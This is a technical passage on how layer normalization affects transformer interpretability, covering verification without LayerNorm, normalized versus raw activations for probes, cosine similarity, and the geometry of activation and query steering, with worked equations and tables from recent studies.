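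*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removed LayerNorm from a modified model the size of GPT-2 small to prove statements about its circuits. The model used sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero, and a simpler activation function in its MLPs. Removing all 25 LayerNorms raised the loss by only 0.0087. This figure compares the altered model with its starting point rather than with a control given the same 5,000 extra training steps, so removal may have raised the loss by more.

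The benefit for proofs is easy to see at the output. Suppose the model prefers token $y$ to token $t$, and someone changes every entry of the final residual stream by at most $\epsilon$. Without a final LayerNorm, the preference is certain to survive exactly when

$$z_y - z_t > \epsilon\sum_k |u_{y,k}-u_{t,k}|,$$

where $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the tokens' unembedding vectors. With a LayerNorm, the change would also alter the divisor, and a proof would have to cover every value it could take. In a tiny model with a different normalizer, one designed to be easier to verify, the verifier couldn't settle this question for half of the 128 inputs in each of two tasks. After retraining without normalization, it settled all of them.

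Even without LayerNorm, proofs at the size of GPT-2 were intractable because attention multiplies queries by keys. Somani therefore replaced an attention head with a short program that selects tokens by their identity and position. The proofs then succeeded on 1,280 prompts for a three-connection circuit that chooses between single and double closing quotes. They apply to the rebuilt model, not the one Somani started with.

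### Designs that never had a divisor

Another way to avoid the divisor is to train without it from the start. Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces each normalization layer with

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number. Each entry of the output depends only on the same entry of the input. In the earlier example, where component A contributes $(3,0)$ and component B contributes $(0,4)$, doubling B would no longer shrink A.

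As Kanavalau and colleagues point out, Dynamic Tanh and a 2026 successor called Derf leave a nonlinear step in the finished model, so that step can't be folded into the weights. Components that write to the same entry still interact. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ omitted, a component that adds 2 to an entry that is 0 produces an output of 0.76. A second component that adds another 2 raises the output by only 0.20, because the tanh is close to saturation.

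Dynamic Tanh is harder to analyse than LayerNorm in one respect. It compresses large entries more than small ones, so an analyst would have to freeze a separate factor for each entry, instead of one per token. Direct logit attribution would still be an approximation if Dynamic Tanh replaced the final LayerNorm.

A model designed for interpretability can still use normalization. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero, which makes their circuits easier to follow. These models keep RMSNorm, partly because its learned scale can be folded into the neighbouring weights without adding any nonzero ones. Folding in LayerNorm's centring would generally make many of the zero weights nonzero, because centring subtracts the mean of all the vector's entries from each one. Anyone analysing these models still has to freeze or recompute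 the RMSNorm divisor.

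## Probing and steering when activations differ in length

In a model that keeps its layer normalization, probes usually read the raw residual stream and steering vectors are usually added to it, although each block receives a normalized copy. A probe can therefore use differences in length that the next block does not receive. Normalizing the activations makes little difference to most language-model probes in the available comparisons, but length matters much more for steering.

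### What a linear probe can absorb

A linear probe computes $w\cdot x + b$ and predicts one class if the result is positive. A researcher could train it on the output of LayerNorm instead of the raw activation $x$. The probe's weights and bias can absorb everything in LayerNorm except the division by $\sigma(x)$, just as the next layer's can.

Even this division changes nothing if the probe has no offset, because dividing by a positive number preserves the sign of $w\cdot x$. With an offset,

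$$\frac{w\cdot x}{\sigma(x)} + b > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w\cdot x + b\,\sigma(x) > 0,$$

so the threshold for $w\cdot x$ grows with the activation's spread. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and a raw probe has a threshold of 2. An activation of length 10 passes if its cosine with $w$ is above 0.2, but one of length 100 needs only 0.02. A probe on normalized activations would require the same cosine from both.

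Normalization could matter more for structural probes, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 to reconstruct the grammatical tree of a sentence. A structural probe is a matrix $B$, trained so that $\lVert B(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2$ approximates the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. Two centred activations that point in the same direction but have lengths of 10 and 30 are 20 apart before normalization and identical after it, an effect that no fixed matrix can reproduce.

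### Syntax probes before and after LayerNorm

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) compared structural probes on raw and normalized activations from GPT-2 small. They trained the probes on annotated newspaper sentences, at 26 points from the embeddings to the final output, and measured the share of tree connections each probe recovered. The best probe on raw activations scored 0.7755, and the best on normalized activations scored 0.7741.

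That gap amounts to about 50 of the roughly 34,000 connections in the evaluation set. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe of each kind at each point, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Across all 26 points, normalization lowered the score by an average of 0.005. The difference exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the raw activations become much longer. A researcher would therefore draw the same conclusion about syntax from raw or normalized activations through most of GPT-2's depth.

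### Probes on direction and on length alone

A more direct test is to separate an activation's length from its direction and train a probe on each. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) does this for seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets that cover truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. The table shows the probes' accuracy on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

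| Model | Raw activation | Direction only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 91.5% | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 92.0% | 92.5% | 45.2% |

In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the probe on direction scored within one percentage point of the probe on the raw activation. The probe on length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing.

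The result is most informative for Gemma. At the layer that Aparin and Gaintseva later used for steering, the length of the last prompt token's activation in the Llama and Qwen models had a standard deviation of only 6% to 9% of its mean, so dividing by the length couldn't change much. In Gemma the figure was 53%, and removing these differences still reduced performance by less than a point. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's lengths vary more because the model also normalizes the output of each block.

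These results don't extend to every property or token position. In the Llama and Qwen models, the activation of a prompt's first token has a very different length from the rest, probably because that token serves as an attention sink. Length alone would therefore be a good clue to whether a token comes first. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt positions, the standard deviation of the length rose to between 100% and 479% of the mean. Activations therefore vary much more in length when a probe is trained on all positions than when it is trained on last tokens.

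### Comparing projections across layers

Normalization helps more when a classifier compares activations from different layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a detector for harmful prompts that does this. For each layer, they found the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts and projected the last token's activation onto it. A small classifier then used seven features of the curve these projections form across layers, including how far it rises from the first layer to the last and how steadily.

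The table shows the detector's average F1 score with and without scaling the vectors to unit length. F1 combines the detector's rates of missed cases and false alarms.

| Vectors scaled to unit length | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Harm direction | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Harm direction and activation | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Scaling the activations added 1.2 to 1.5 points, and scaling both vectors added 1.8 to 2.3. (The paper's text puts the gain from scaling both at 1.3 to 1.8 points, which does not match these scores.)

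Normalization probably helps because the residual stream gets longer with depth. An activation with a cosine of 0.1 to the harm direction has a projection of 1 if its length is 10, and 10 if its length is 100. Without normalization, the curve can rise because the stream grows, even if the activation doesn't turn towards the harm direction. A probe on a single layer doesn't have this problem, so the gain is not evidence that ordinary probes would improve as much.

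### Image models with unscaled features

*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 image models trained on unlabelled pictures. Normalizing the features strongly improved the probes for SimSiam and MaskFeat but made no difference for DINO. A ranking of models by probe accuracy could therefore depend on whether researchers normalized the features first.

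Marks and colleagues used batch normalization, which divides each feature by its spread across many pictures, rather than dividing each activation by its own length. A linear probe can reproduce the effect of batch normalization exactly by adjusting its weights and bias, so any gain must come from making the probe easier to train.

Their fine-tuning results support this explanation. When they trained the whole MaskFeat model on a new task, batch normalization helped a lot in short training runs but only a little in long ones. They also used the same training settings for every model, which may have suited some models' feature scales better than others.

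Nearest-neighbour classifiers label a picture by finding the most similar labelled pictures. They are more sensitive to differences in scale because they have no weights that could compensate for a feature with unusually large values.

### A few large entries can dominate cosine similarity

None of these studies reports that normalizing activations reverses a result, for example that a probe detects a property in raw activations but not in normalized ones. The closest case concerns cosine similarity, which researchers use to judge whether a model represents two words alike. Earlier measurements suggested that representations get worse in later layers, where random words looked almost as similar as two uses of the same word.

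*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) shows that between one and five entries of the activation vector can dominate both cosine similarity and ordinary distance. These "rogue dimensions" have values far from zero. Correcting for them made similarity agree better with human judgments, and this agreement no longer appeared to decline in later layers.

A single large entry can dominate cosine similarity. Suppose two vectors each have 768 entries, one of which is 100 in both vectors, while the others are unrelated values of +1 or −1. Their cosine similarity is about 0.93. Without the large entry, it would be close to zero. Dividing each vector by its length doesn't help, because cosine similarity already does that, so the remedy has to treat individual entries differently.

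The learned scale $\gamma$ can shrink very large entries inside the model. Kobayashi and colleagues found that $\gamma$ tends to be small where feed-forward outputs are very large, so a raw similarity score may give great weight to entries that $\gamma$ greatly reduces before they reach the next block. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the entries that dominate similarity do not dominate the model's behaviour. A trained probe can give these entries small weights, but cosine similarity has no weights to adjust. This may be why cosine similarity led to a false conclusion here, while probes have mostly been robust.

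### How adding a vector turns an activation

Steering changes the activation instead of only measuring it, so its length matters directly. Let $x$ have length $r$, let $s$ be a steering direction of length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine between them. Adding $\alpha s$ gives a vector with

$$\lVert x+\alpha s\rVert = \sqrt{r^2+2\alpha rc+\alpha^2}, \qquad \cos(x+\alpha s,\,s) = \frac{rc+\alpha}{\lVert x+\alpha s\rVert}.$$

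Thus $\alpha$ changes both the angle and the length, by amounts that depend on the activation. If $x$ is perpendicular to $s$, it turns by $\arctan(\alpha/r)$. The table shows the effect of $\alpha = 10$.

| Original length | Turn towards $s$ | New length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.4° | 11.2 |
| 10 | 45.0° | 14.1 |
| 30 | 18.4° | 31.6 |
| 100 | 5.7° | 100.5 |

The starting angle matters too. An activation of length 10 that starts 120° away from $s$ ends up 60° away after the same push, and its length is still 10.

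*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) uses this geometry to argue for specifying angles directly. Because RMSNorm removes differences in length, adding a steering vector along $s$ before the norm has the same effect on the next block as rotating $x$ in the plane of $x$ and $s$. The rotation is always less than 180°, because even a very large addition can only bring the activation into line with $s$. Removing the component along $s$, another common intervention, corresponds to rotating the activation until it is at right angles to $s$.

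This equivalence holds for what the next block receives, but the residual stream keeps the extra length. Suppose a researcher multiplies the steered activation $y$ by a positive number $\beta$. The next block's output $f(y)$ stays the same, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, and the stream after that block is

$$\beta y + f(y).$$

A larger $\beta$ therefore makes the block's output a smaller part of the total. The length of a steered activation can still affect the result, but only by changing how large the activation is compared with what later blocks add.

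### Choosing a strength that works across layers

Because activations get longer with depth, a strength that works in one layer may be useless in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by setting the push as a fraction of each activation's own length:

$$y = x + \alpha\,\lVert x\rVert\,s.$$

If an activation is at right angles to $s$, a strength of 0.5 now always turns it by 26.6°, and a strength of 1 turns it by 45°. The paper uses this rule for all four additive methods it compares, so differences between them come from their steering directions, not their scales. The final angle still depends on each activation's initial angle to $s$.

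Differences in activation length probably don't explain why a steering vector works on one prompt and fails on another at the same layer. In the Llama and Qwen models, the lengths of last-token activations vary by less than 10%. If adding the vector turns a typical activation by 10°, it turns one that is 9% longer by about 9.2°, and that difference is unlikely to reverse an effect.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found other predictors of success. Steering was more reliable when the examples used to build the vector agreed on its direction, and when activations for the two opposite behaviours were well separated along it. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents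 a behaviour. Scaling the steering vector to each activation's length would not improve that approximation.

### Six ways to steer

Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of angle and length by comparing six steering rules that used the same direction. They applied each rule at every token position, three quarters of the way through the model.

| Rule | Keeps the length? | Same final angle for every token? |
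|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | No | No |
| Add a fixed vector, then restore the length | Yes | No |
| Rotate by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Add as much as each token needs to reach a target angle | No | Yes |
| Rotate each token to the target angle | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate to the target angle, then rescale the length | No | Yes |

They expressed the target as a cosine with the steering direction. For rules that don't bring every activation to the same final angle, they chose the strength that gave the target cosine on average.

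In the last rule, $\beta$ changes only the length. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much steering damaged the model by dividing the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text by the unsteered model's. The table shows averages over models and datasets.

| Target cosine | Length × 0.9 | Length kept | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
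| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

The activation's length hardly matters when steering is weak, but at the strongest setting, making the activation 20% longer cuts the damage almost in half. Scores for the intended behaviour differed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has too little room left for other information. But normalization removes the length before the next block, so a longer activation can't give that block any more room. A more specific explanation is that steering at constant length weakens the original content relative to the outputs that later blocks add. If an activation starts at right angles to the steering direction, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 with that direction shrinks its original content to $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}$, or 71%, of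 its former size.

Simple addition leaves the original content at full size and makes the whole vector 1.4 times as long. This fits another result, in which adding just enough to each token to reach a given angle did less damage at high strengths than rotating to that angle. It also suggests that the best length could be above 1.2, the largest value tested.

Restoring the length after adding a fixed vector, however, made little difference. This comparison also changes only the length, and Aparin and Gaintseva don't explain why the effect was so much smaller. Keeping the length didn't guarantee stability either. Rotating by a fixed angle, which also keeps the length, did much more damage at high strengths than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length. This is possibly because adding a fixed vector barely turns a very long activation, such as an attention sink's, while a fixed rotation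 turns it as far as any other.

The advantage of lengthening is also limited in practice. Even the best result at a cosine of 0.7 multiplies perplexity by 83.5, far too much for a usable model. With the length kept, the target behaviour improved by 6.0 percentage points at a cosine of 0.3, 6.7 at 0.5 and only 3.5 at 0.7. Steering could therefore achieve most of the benefit at a strength where length made almost no difference.

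### Steering that moves attention between tokens

Some methods steer the queries inside attention heads instead of the residual stream, which brings the attention softmax into play. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, worked out what this does to the attention weights. Adding $\lambda s$ to a query changes the attention score of token $j$, whose key is $k_j$, by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, s\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

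where $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query. Softmax cancels any change that all tokens share, so steering affects attention only through differences:

$$\delta_j-\delta_i = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,s\cdot(k_j-k_i).$$

Attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. If steering raises the scores of all the other tokens by 1 relative to these, their share falls from 80% to about 60%, and with a rise of 2 it falls to 35%. Because the weights sum to one, steering can reduce attention to the important tokens by raising the other scores, without lowering theirs.

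In the experiments, stronger steering drew more attention away from the important tokens and lowered scores on unrelated tasks. In one example, a steered model solving a maths problem wrote that the prompt did not give the price of a pizza, although it did.

Changing a query affects only attention, so preventing all changes in attention would also prevent steering. Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP, instead removes the parts of the steering vector that move attention from important to unimportant tokens, and does so only in the 20% of heads most at risk. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last column averages scores on tests of instruction-following, science, common sense and maths.

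| | Steering target: truthfulness | Maths (GSM8K) | Four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 55.5 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the gain in truthfulness and avoided most of the damage to other abilities. The damage from ordinary steering is large partly because Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best for the target behaviour, without regard to those abilities.

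Accuracy is harder to protect from steering when prompts are long. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens of text, its accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. The steering vector was meant only to make the model put its answer in quotation marks.

These results are good evidence that moving attention causes much of the damage in query steering. They may not apply to vectors added to the residual stream, which change queries, keys, values and MLP inputs at once.

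### Why steady steering can look like a switch

The output softmax can also make a gradual steering effect look sudden. Suppose each unit of steering strength adds 1 to the log-odds of some behaviour. The table shows the behaviour's probability for two prompts whose log-odds start at −6 and −2.

| Steering strength | Prompt starting at −6 | Prompt starting at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 11.9% |
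| 2 | 1.8% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.97% |

Every unit of steering has the same effect on the log-odds for both prompts. Yet steering seems to do almost nothing to the first prompt up to a strength of 2 and then to dominate between 4 and 8, and the second prompt seems to have a much lower threshold. In the same way, a component that always adds 2 can look important or irrelevant depending on the baseline.

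A researcher who tested only a strength of 4 might conclude that the vector works on the second prompt but not on the first. Some of the variation between prompts in steering experiments could arise this way, but cases where steering has the opposite of its intended effect can't, because adding to the log-odds always raises the probability.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) also uses log-odds in its theory of how next-token probabilities change with steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues report related experiments in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). As they added examples to the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its behaviour followed an S-shaped curve. Steering with different strengths shifted the curve.

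The curve would shift like this if examples and steering both added to the log-odds, since steering would then change how many examples the language model needs to reach 50%. Bigelow and colleagues built a model of this kind, in which steering changes the language model's "belief state", and used it to predict results at steering strengths left out of the fit. But a shifted curve alone doesn't show that doubling the strength doubles the change in log-odds.

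Layer normalization gives a reason to expect that it won't at high strengths. Consider a steering vector added just before the final RMSNorm, at right angles to an activation of length $r$. Its contribution to a logit difference is proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r^2+\alpha^2}}.$$

For $r = 10$, raising the steering strength from 1 to 2 almost doubles the steering vector's contribution, but raising it from 10 to 20 increases the contribution by only 26%. This contribution has a fixed maximum. The normalizer also shrinks the original activation's contribution, to 71% of its unsteered value at a strength of 10 and 45% at 20. Very strong steering therefore adds little influence while further reducing the contribution of what the model computed from the prompt.

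Plotting the log-odds against steering strength can separate these effects. If the probability jumps but the log-odds rise in a straight line, the apparent threshold comes from the output softmax. The final normalization would make the log-odds curve level off at high strengths. If the log-odds also jump, something earlier in the network must have changed abruptly, such as an attention head that switched from one token to another.
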